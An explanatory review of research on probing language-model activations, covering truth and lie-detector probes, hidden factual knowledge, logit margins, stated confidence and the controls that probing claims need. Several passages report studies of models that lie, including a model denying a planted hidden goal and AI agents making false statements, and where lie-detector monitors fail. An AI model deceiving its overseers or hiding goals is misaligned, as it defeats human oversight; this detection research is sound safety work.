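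A gain over the baseline does not always mean that a probe has found new information. Liang, Yue and colleagues tested probes that predict when image classifiers are right (*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, 2026). They generated artificial labels from the classifier's confidence alone, so extra internal signals could add nothing. A nonlinear probe given those signals still showed a gain in 308 of 600 comparisons. The baseline probe was poorly fitted because the training software kept the version of each probe with the best accuracy, while the comparison was based on the quality of its probabilities. Selecting versions by the quality of their probabilities removed the false gains, but the corrected comparison missed a weak real signal in all 40 trials.

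### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by erasing or altering that information and observing the model's behavior, as in the swap of "spider" for "ant".

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues erased grammatical information from BERT, another early language model. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Erasing information about broad parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%, so BERT was probably using the part-of-speech information. A probe could also identify where phrases begin, with 85% accuracy compared with 59% for guessing, but erasing that information left word-prediction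 accuracy at 94.2%. BERT may have used the information in an earlier layer, so a null result applies only to the place where researchers intervened.

Erasure can also remove too much. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for labels of grammatical relations. The original method removed 779 directions and left 8.7% accuracy, but removing 779 random directions left just 4.7%, so the drop was not evidence that the model used the labels. Removing only the 41 directions that separate the class averages gave a clearer result, with 79.5% accuracy compared with 94.0% for random directions. Accuracy recovered when the researchers supplied the correct labels, which suggests that the erasure had removed little else.

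A direction that detects a property well may still be poor for controlling the model's behavior. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of a smaller Llama model while it answered factual questions. Most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly raised the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, but the general direction, which detected truth across all their datasets, slightly lowered that preference.

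### How far truth and deception probes transfer

A probe for truth or lying is most useful on cases that nobody has labeled, so it has to work beyond its training data. Many probes fail when the statements change in simple ways. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on early layers were almost perfect on plain factual statements. On the same statements with a "not" added, their AUC was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes on middle layers handled both. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transferred among tests of factual recall but generally not to other tasks, where the probe directions had little in common.

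Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred more broadly, across definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The same probes did little better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.55, when a model changed its answer to agree with a user. But a single linear probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them, so the datasets shared a signal that training on one kind of example was not enough to find. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Probes trained on one set of common misconceptions transferred with AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66, and adding other datasets to the training data helped considerably.

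Deception probes have an additional problem because researchers often obtain examples of lies by instructing the model to lie. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) had an AUC of 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter model. It separated requested lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but barely detected spontaneous lies, which made up 122 of the 2,928 deceptive responses. Such probes may be detecting the instruction to lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes that distinguished honest from deceptive instructions even when the reply made no claim.

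von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built tests that separate truth from features that usually accompany it. In one, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to judge a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", against a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". The others separate truth from likely wording and from the beliefs of a character the model is playing. Each of eight published probes failed at least one test. A new linear probe, whose training data included answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three.

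The best evidence for transfer comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes on 163,016 varied transcripts. Most of the lies contradicted something earlier in the same conversation. The paper then tested two models that gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal, which was a lie for only one of them. The probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995, although no reader could tell from the text which one was lying. Probes also distinguished a single model's true goal from other goals, with an AUC of up to 0.997, so they were detecting more than a difference between two models. Together with the earlier failures, this suggests that narrow training data explains much of the poor transfer, though probes that work on planted goals may not work on lies that arise in other ways.

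### What a probing result has to report

Researchers should report where the labels came from, which layers, positions and prompt wordings they tried, and how they chose among them. They should present the probe's score alongside those of a matched control with random labels and the strongest text-only classifier, all from the same data split. If they claim that activations hold more information than the model's stated answers, they should also include the logit margin in the comparison.

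Researchers should test one frozen probe on all new groups and report a separate result for each, because an average can hide a failure like the one on spontaneous lies. AUC alone is not enough to evaluate a probe meant to raise alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Conclusions from a probe should claim no more than the controls support. According to *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies probes for hidden malicious instructions, researchers can claim that a probe distinguishes clean inputs from a particular attack on a particular dataset, but not that it detects malicious content if a classifier that sees only metadata, such as prompt length, does nearly as well. Claiming that the model uses the information requires an intervention. A failed probe supports an even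 weaker conclusion, since the information may be at another layer or in a form that this type of probe cannot read.

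## How to measure what a model says

Whether a model seems to have information that is missing from its output depends on both the probe and how researchers measure that output. They can score the text the model writes, its choice between fixed options, the confidence it states, or the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Qwen3-0.6B, the small model that answered YES to every logic question, has an AUC of 0.5 when scored on its answers and 0.887 when scored on the logits behind them. A probe with an AUC of 0.9 would seem to reveal hidden information if compared with the answers, but it would barely improve on the logits.

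### Free text and forced choices

Users see free text, but it is awkward to score because researchers have to match each reply to one of the possible answers, and some replies are refusals or contain no answer. A forced choice avoids this problem by taking the most probable of the allowed answer tokens, such as YES and NO or the letters A to D.

The two methods can give different results for the same model. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, asked six chat models multiple-choice survey questions. They compared the option letter with the highest probability at the start of the reply with the option chosen in the full reply. The two differed on up to 66.2% of questions for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and on as few as 13.3% for the largest. When a chat model opens with "Sure" or declines to answer, the letter probabilities at the first token are a poor guide to the rest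 of its reply. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0% when graded on its full reply and 34.9% when graded on its first-token probabilities.

A forced yes or no also reflects more than the model's verdict. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the verdict from the model's preferences for the word "yes" or "no" and for whichever option the prompt lists first. When asked separately whether they approve of an action and whether they oppose it, models too often answer yes to both or no to both. Average accuracy can hide this kind of bias, so *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) computes accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is yes and questions whose right answer is no, and uses the lower figure as its baseline. A model that always says yes then scores 0% instead of 50%.

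### Stated confidence

Researchers can also ask a model how sure it is. A graded reply could convey the degree of confidence that a yes or no leaves out, as "surely" and "probably" did for the imaginary sender with four credences. But small models barely vary the number they give. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, collected 15,000 confidence ratings from five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Of these ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher on a scale from 0 to 100.

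The models also reported their confidence in two other formats. One offered five labels from CERTAIN to NO_IDEA. The other let the model answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass, so passing makes sense only if the model is less than two-thirds sure. Yet models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of at least 90. Rank correlations between the three formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, which suggests that the formats measured largely different things.

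In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) report a more extreme pattern on chains of arithmetic with a planted error. Stated confidence took only two values, and the error rates at those two values were indistinguishable.

The wording of an answer also affects how much confidence a model states in it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave models answers and had them state only the probability that each was correct. On a trivia dataset, replacing one accepted form of a right answer with the dataset's preferred form raised the stated probability by 0.114. Across four datasets, models gave a right answer a probability only 0.056 higher than a plausible wrong one.

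Some information is lost when the model prints its confidence as a number. If it writes "95", the reader can't see the probabilities of the other digits it might have written. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes averaging over those alternatives to get a finer-grained score.

Stated probabilities can be badly scaled and still rank answers fairly well. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with the stated probabilities of GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, on forecasting questions. The probe's calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy, was 0.054, compared with 0.287 for the stated probabilities. But the probe's advantage in ranking was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for leakage. Much of the calibration gap may therefore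 come from the scale of the stated probabilities, which researchers could correct without access to activations.

### Scoring answers by their probability

Researchers who can see token probabilities don't need to ask for a confidence rating. They can compute how likely the model is to write a given answer $a$ to a question $q$ by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's $n$ tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it:

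$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

The likelihood of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. This product shrinks with every added token, so it favors short answers. Taking the $n$th root, where $n$ is the number of tokens, corrects for length. For example, an answer of three tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a likelihood of 0.125 and a length-normalized likelihood of 0.5.

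Both scores measure how readily the model would produce an answer. Researchers use P(True) to measure whether it would accept one. The prompt gives a question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested this measure on Anthropic models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*.

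The three scores can rank the same answers very differently. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Candidate answer | Correct | P(a given q) | Length-normalized | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 |
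| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 |
| Right-wrong pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Gemma would almost never write "Volvo Buses", yet when asked to check that answer, it assigned a 98% chance that it was true. It gave "BMW Group" the same score, so P(True) did not show which answer was correct either. But P(True) ranked answers better than both likelihoods for every combination of three models and four kinds of facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tried asking the models to state a score, but dropped this method because it performed poorly.

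All of these scores depend on the text before the answer, because token probabilities do. Kim and Kang took answers from five models on four datasets and scored the same answers in different contexts. After a bare question, the length-normalized likelihood had an average AUC of 0.568 for telling right answers from wrong ones, well below the 0.702 for stated confidence. After the prompt that had produced the answers, which asked for a guess and a probability, the likelihood's AUC was 0.757. This change of context clearly reversed which measure was better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. A probe with an AUC of 0.73 would therefore outperform the likelihood measured after the bare question, but not the likelihood measured after the original prompt.

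### A verdict that the answers hide

The most direct score for a yes-or-no question is the logit margin, which is the YES logit minus the NO logit. A forced choice gives YES whenever the margin is above zero. Villuri and colleagues used the margin to find where Qwen3-0.6B lost its verdict on the logic questions.

Their test has 30 proof structures, each written out on 20 topics, which gives 600 sets of premises. Each set comes with its true conclusion and a false version that differs by one change in meaning, usually an added or removed "not". The model answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions. It also answered YES to another 503 false conclusions that the team generated with fixed rules, and changing the order of the two options made no difference.

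A linear probe on the model's activations, trained on 29 structures and tested on the one left out, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. Part of that score reflects how plausible the conclusions sound, since a probe still reached 0.817 without the premises in the prompt. Plausibility helps much less with false conclusions that use the same words but swap who does what. On these, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so the model was, to some extent, checking conclusions against the premises.

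The margin's AUC of 0.887 shows that most of the information in this verdict reaches the output. But all 1,200 margins were positive, so the model answered YES for every conclusion. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

### Moving the threshold

If the margins rank conclusions well but all lie on one side of zero, a different threshold should make the answers more accurate. In the earlier example with five statements, moving the threshold from 0 to 1 raises accuracy from 60% to 80% without changing the AUC.

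Villuri and colleagues fitted one threshold on 29 proof structures and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for every structure. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Placing the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and requires no labeled examples, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid.

The right threshold depends on the prompt. When the team fitted a threshold on one phrasing and applied it to another, accuracy was 77–83% if the two phrasings produced similar margins and 63–75% if their average margins differed by about two standard deviations. The team also tested five models with different phrasings, answer words and option orders. In the 90 combinations that used meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The AUC of the margins changed far less.

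Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect as fitting a threshold. The average margin dropped from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.4%. The AUC hardly changed on the same questions, rising from 0.880 to 0.893. Most of the improvement came from shifting every margin by the same amount, but the examples also changed the ranking, which had a correlation of 0.79 with the ranking before. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar effect with P(True), whose values tended to be near 50% without examples. Adding examples improved their calibration more than their AUC.

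Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, about the same as the 89.8% that the probe achieved on activations from before any reasoning. The original margins supported only about 81% accuracy, so the written reasoning probably added computation, as in the prime-number example.

Larger Qwen3 models mostly placed the threshold correctly without help:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
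|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead over the margin, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in free text because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Of its other replies, 93.7% were correct. The larger model had mainly failed to follow the answer format, but someone who compared the probe with free text alone might conclude that it concealed more than the smaller one.

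The evidence suggests that a constant YES does not come from training models to please users. Before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the 0.6B model's average margin was already 2.6 standard deviations above zero, while the 4B model's was close to zero.

### Three diagnoses

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues compare the margin with a probe to distinguish three possible causes:

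- **A miscalibrated threshold.** The margin ranks the cases well, but nearly all margins lie on one side of zero. Moving the threshold repairs the answers.
- **A misaligned readout.** A probe ranks the cases well but the margin does not. The activations carry the verdict in a direction that the YES and NO logits miss, so recovering it requires access to the activations.
- **Absent information.** Neither ranks the cases well, so there is nothing to recover, at least for a linear probe.

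On the logic questions, the main problem was the threshold. The direction that the 0.6B model uses to choose between YES and NO separated valid from invalid conclusions 75% as well as the probe's direction did. In the 4B model, the two directions separated them equally well.

The team then built a maze task to check that the comparison does not find hidden verdicts in every task. An ant follows instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the model judges a statement about where it ends up. Every false position is the true end point of another path, so the statement alone does not reveal whether it is true, and a probe given only the statement had an AUC of exactly 0.500. On paths of four to six steps, the 0.6B model's margin reached 0.538 and the probe used in the comparison reached 0.581. The diagnosis was that the information was absent, as one would expect if the model cannot follow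 such long paths without writing anything down.

On paths of two or three steps, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The probe's lead of 0.118 is larger than any on the logic questions, and a new threshold could help only a little because the margin is so weak. A bad threshold explains most of the gap on the logic task, but it may not do so where a model has only partly worked out the answer.

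Another failure fits none of the three diagnoses. In 30 combinations, the model had to answer with arbitrary letters, such as "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. With one option order, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. The model still separated valid from invalid conclusions, but it attached its verdicts to the wrong letters. Accuracy stayed near 50% after calibration because no threshold can repair a reversed ranking. A researcher who knew about the reversal could flip the margin's sign, but one who saw only the answers might conclude that the model could not do logic.

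These results all come from synthetic tasks in English and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the probe's small lead at 8B is weak evidence about natural questions or much larger models. None of the experiments intervened on the activations to move the threshold inside the model.

### When the wording gives the answer away

Unlike a one-word answer, free text has a style, length and structure that could reveal whether it is right. Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions and trained probes to predict which were correct. They compared the probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

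When the team labeled answers by matching keywords, the ten features transferred to new cases with an AUC of 0.870, compared with 0.856 for the probe. The gap widened when two language models judged correctness instead. For the 4B model under the strict standard, the features reached 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to see in the text. Keyword labels had also made the probes look better than they were, because they partly depend on wording, which activations also encode.

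Studies that predict success from the prompt face a similar problem. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers to a question would disagree. They compared each probe, at the earliest layer where it worked, with a classifier that used only the words of the question. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, the probe did not beat the classifier. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved predictions of correctness over simple features of the prompt by at most about 3 percentage points.

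Other studies find that activations add information beyond readable or surface features. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) tested verifiers of written reasoning on seven models. Probes had an average AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for a classifier that used 119 readable features. The part of the probes' scores that those features could not predict still had an AUC of 0.66. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations alone were barely better than surface features on school math problems (0.745 compared with 0.731), but the two together reached 0.797.

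The choice of baseline affects how impressive such results look. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.881 for a probe and 0.657 for prompt length. This rules out prompt length as the explanation, but a classifier that read the whole programming task might have scored much closer to the probe.

### Asking about language or reading its probabilities

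Linguists faced the same measurement problem when they began to test language models on grammar. They can ask a model whether "Every child have studied" is a good English sentence, or they can check whether the model assigns that sentence a lower probability than "Every child has studied".

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared prompting with reading probabilities directly on six models, including versions of GPT-3. They tested next-word prediction, choices between two words, judgments of single sentences and comparisons of sentence pairs. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best results. A model's answers correlated more weakly with its probabilities as the task and its prompt became less like plain next-word prediction.

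Prompted accuracy improved when the models saw both sentences and chose between them. A biased threshold could explain part of the improvement. A model that leans toward "Yes" will accept bad sentences when it judges them one at a time, but that bias doesn't matter when the options are "1" and "2". Seeing both sentences also makes the difference between them more obvious, so we can't separate the two explanations with this experiment.

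Linguists distinguish competence, what speakers know, from performance, what they do with that knowledge. Hu and Levy suggest treating a model's sentence probabilities as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. On this view, a model that fails a prompted grammar test may still have learned the rule.

Reading a model's probabilities no longer always gives higher scores than prompting it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Models below 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared sentence probabilities, and larger ones did better when prompted. Both methods were fairly accurate but often disagreed about individual items. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

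Song and colleagues then asked whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities. If they do, the answers should predict those probabilities better than they predict another model's, even when the two models are nearly identical. In pairs of models that differed only in their random initial weights, each model's answers predicted the other's probabilities about as well as its own. In the logic test, the answer was the margin with a threshold applied, so a large gap between the answer and the margin indicated a bad threshold. Answers about grammar have no such fixed relation to sentence probabilities, so a gap between them may mean that the two methods draw on different knowledge.

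## Facts that models rank correctly but do not state

The Volvo B58 question comes from *Inside-Out*, in which Gekhman and colleagues tested whether models hold more factual knowledge than appears in their outputs. A probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations ranked all the answers correctly, but none of the three scores computed from its token probabilities did.

### Measuring knowledge by ranking answers

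One answer is weak evidence of what a model knows, because another wording of the question or another random draw might have produced a different one. Gekhman and colleagues therefore take a list of plausible answers to a question $q$ and check how well a score sorts them. If $A$ is the set of correct answers on the list, $B$ the set of wrong ones and $S$ the score, then

$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\big]$$

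K is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. It resembles the AUC, but it only compares answers to the same question and gives no credit for ties. A stricter version, $K^*$, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise. (The full definition averages over all wordings of a question. The experiments used one wording each to save computation.)

The list for the Volvo B58 has two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs:

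| Score | Wrong answers below "Volvo" | Wrong answers below "Volvo Buses" | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 3 | 0 | 3/8 |
| Length-normalized likelihood | 2 | 0 | 2/8 |
| P(True) | 2 | 3 | 5/8 |
| Probe | 4 | 4 | 8/8 |

The probe ranked every pair correctly, but only just. It gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465, "Volvo" 0.080 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, "BMW Group", 0.065. All six scores are below 0.5, so the probe would have rejected every answer at the usual cut-off, but K depends only on the order of the scores.

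Gekhman and colleagues define a model as having hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some score computed from its activations has a higher average K than every score computed from its output probabilities, and the difference is statistically significant. Nobody can test every possible output score, and they tested only the three in the table, so a better way of questioning the model might close part of the gap. They also tried only one kind of probe, and a better probe might widen the gap.

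### A thousand answers per question

The questions ask who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product or which label represents a musician. The researchers chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. For each question, the model gave its greedy answer and 1,000 random samples, and another language model compared these with a reference answer. The reference answer was missing from the samples for 64% of questions, so the researchers added it to the list in those cases. Sampling from the model produces wrong answers that it is likely to give, such as "BMW", which a list of random companies might not include.

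The probe is a linear classifier trained on 2,000 other questions. It could have learned facts from those questions instead of reading them from the activations, so the team kept the people, products and other entities in the training questions out of the test. As a check, they also trained classifiers on the words alone and on the models' starting vectors. On new pairs, these classifiers reached 49–51% accuracy, no better than guessing, while a probe on the activations reached 64.0%.

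A probe might also learn to detect whether the model can answer a question, which would not help it choose between two answers to the same question. The team therefore trained it almost entirely on questions the model could probably answer. Each training pair contained a correct answer from greedy decoding and a wrong answer sampled from the same model at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common.

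The probe had the highest K in all 12 combinations of model and relation. On average, its K exceeded that of the best output score by 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. These are relative differences, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.57 would count as 14%. A smaller experiment on Qwen3-32B, with 200 samples per question, found a gap of 12.5%. This is too little evidence that the gap shrinks with model size, since the gaps of the three smaller models differ by a factor of four.

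P(True) was always the best output score. The models could often verify an answer that they were unlikely to generate, so asking them to check a list of answers can recover some of the facts that their ordinary answers leave out. For Llama, P(True) came much closer to the probe than either likelihood did.

### Right answers that never come up

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. This share falls to 7.2% if the correct answer's likelihood must also be below 1%. An answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 samples probably has less than a 0.3% chance of appearing in any one sample, so drawing a few hundred more would rarely produce it.

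Some of these cases must be luck. If only one answer is correct, a random ranking would put it first one time in 100 on a list of 100, but one time in six on a list of six, like the one for the Volvo B58. Most lists were probably much longer than six. Judging by the number of answers the team labeled, the lists for the marriage questions averaged more than 200, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the 9%.

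Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples:

| Method of choosing an answer | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 13.3 |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2 |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0 |
| Sample with the highest likelihood | 22.3 |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, with the correct answer added to the list | 32.0 |
| A correct sample whenever there is one | 44.3 |

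The probe improves on greedy decoding by 12% in relative terms but only 2.5 percentage points. It often chose a wrong answer when the model had also sampled a correct one. Gemma, which had the largest gap in K, gained the least, from 22.7% to 23.7%, while Llama went from 22.1% to 25.4%. K counts every pair, but choosing an answer depends only on which one ranks first. The comparison leaves out P(True), so it doesn't show that choosing this well requires the activations.

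An earlier study by Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions, including those where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one. In that group, the most frequent answer is wrong by definition, so even a modestly accurate probe would look impressive.

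### Where researchers look for the signal

Orgad and colleagues let models answer in full sentences and found that the signal of whether the answer was right was strongest at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.85 at the last token of the answer, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the reply.

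The choice of tokens also matters for output scores. A score based on the least certain token had an AUC of 0.63 over the whole reply but 0.75 over the answer tokens alone. The gap between the best probe and the output score is therefore 0.22 if the score covers the whole reply, but 0.10 if both use the answer tokens. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gap at the answer tokens was only 0.04 (0.83 compared with 0.79).

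Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other datasets, ten in all, ranging from trivia and math to film reviews. The probes often did better than chance on a new dataset but rarely beat the output score. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. A probe that ranks spouses and record labels correctly may therefore be of little use for arithmetic. *Inside-Out* trained and tested its probe on the same four relations, so it did not test whether the probe works on other tasks.

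### A trained probe against untrained outputs

A misplaced threshold explained most of the gap on Villuri and colleagues' logic questions, but it cannot explain a gap in K. Shifting the scores by a constant, or recalibrating them in any other way that preserves their order, doesn't change K. The output scores in *Inside-Out* must therefore rank some answers wrongly.

But the probe learned from 2,000 labeled pairs, and the output scores had no such training. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT2-XL's outputs were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate than its probe on science questions, and they became more accurate than the probe after the team trained the model on correct answers. Each question had one right answer and one wrong one, so accuracy here is the same as K with a single pair. Training a whole model may teach it new facts, so the improvement doesn't prove that the original outputs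 could have done as well.

*InnerThoughts* supports the same concern. A small network trained on activations from all layers improved multiple-choice answers, sometimes by about as much as fine-tuning the model did. A fairer test of hidden knowledge, which *Inside-Out* does not include, would train the model to judge answers using the same 2,000 pairs, then compare the resulting P(True) with the probe.

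Liu and colleagues found that probes outperformed the model's answers largely because the probes' probabilities were better calibrated. GPT-J's probabilities for its answers were poorly calibrated on two of three datasets, while the probe's closely matched its accuracy. Since each method did better on different questions, combining them could help. A weighted average of their probabilities scored 90.5% on the science questions, compared with 88.6% for the probe and 84.1% for the answers. The final activation determines the output probabilities, so the linear probe must have missed information that the model's output layer could use. A probe's lead over the answers is therefore the difference between what the answers miss and what the probe misses.

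### Knowledge, difficulty or opinion

Many earlier probing results concern invented true and false statements, as *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) points out, and may not apply to claims that models generate themselves. Studies that use models' own answers have a different problem, because a probe can predict whether a model will be right just by recognizing which questions are easy.

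Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, measured how much of this signal is private to the model. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations at the end of the question from either that model or a different one. Across full test sets, the other models' activations generally worked about as well, because two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math questions. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, a model's own activations worked about 5% better for facts and no better for math. K avoids the problem of easy questions because each pair contains a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

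K does not show whether the probe detects that an answer is true or only that the model judges it true. The two usually agree, so Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for cases where they conflict. Lu sampled right and wrong answers to the same questions, asked the model whether each was correct, and kept the answers it judged confidently. Lu then used the average difference between activations for right and wrong answers as a truth direction. If this direction tracked truth, right answers that the model judged wrong would score higher than wrong answers that it judged right.

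In eight tests on four models, Lu took a direction from math questions and applied it to questions about film actors, or the reverse. In all eight, the direction tended to rank the wrong answers that the model endorsed above the correct ones, with AUCs from 0.567 to 0.874. Lu deliberately selected these conflicts between correct and endorsed answers, so the figures do not show how often such errors occur in ordinary use. A probe that stays within one subject may also do better.

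The probe in *Inside-Out* ranked answers better than P(True) did, so it can't simply be copying P(True). But P(True) depends on the wording of one prompt, and the probe could be a less noisy measure of the same underlying estimate. In that case, averaging P(True) over several wordings should close much of the gap.

### Supplying the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for unstated facts without training a probe. They gave 16 open-weight models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the models' errors, while a random first token lowered accuracy. Larger models made fewer errors, but the share corrected did not fall with size and was still 40–50% in the models with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

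The correct first token might help only by narrowing the possible answers, as with the first-letter cue for "unilateralism". Sok and colleagues therefore compared it with a wrong first token that began an answer of the same type and to which the model gave about the same probability. They used only questions where the model would rarely have begun with the correct token. Four models were more certain when continuing from the correct token in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

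This preference is modest, but it can't be an artifact of probe training. It comes from the token probabilities, so it isn't hidden knowledge as *Inside-Out* defines it. The preference shows that a model can recognize a correct beginning that it would not choose, though finding that beginning without help is harder. When the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B try 36 possible first characters, the results included a correct answer for two-thirds of the questions, but the model usually assigned higher confidence to its own wrong answer.

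### Larger models and written reasoning

The activations of the largest commercial models are not public, so outside researchers must test recall through text. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could answer direct questions about it without that passage. For example, a model might complete a passage about the band Oasis's first concert but fail to say which band first played at the Boardwalk club.

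GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet without written reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third. Part of this difference comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four other tests. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%. Results for the same fact are not independent, so this calculation overstates the effect, but the published gap still reflects more than failed recall.

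Comparisons are more convincing when they apply the same standard to both sides. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when it reversed that order. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. As with P(True) and generation, the models could recognize answers they had trouble producing.

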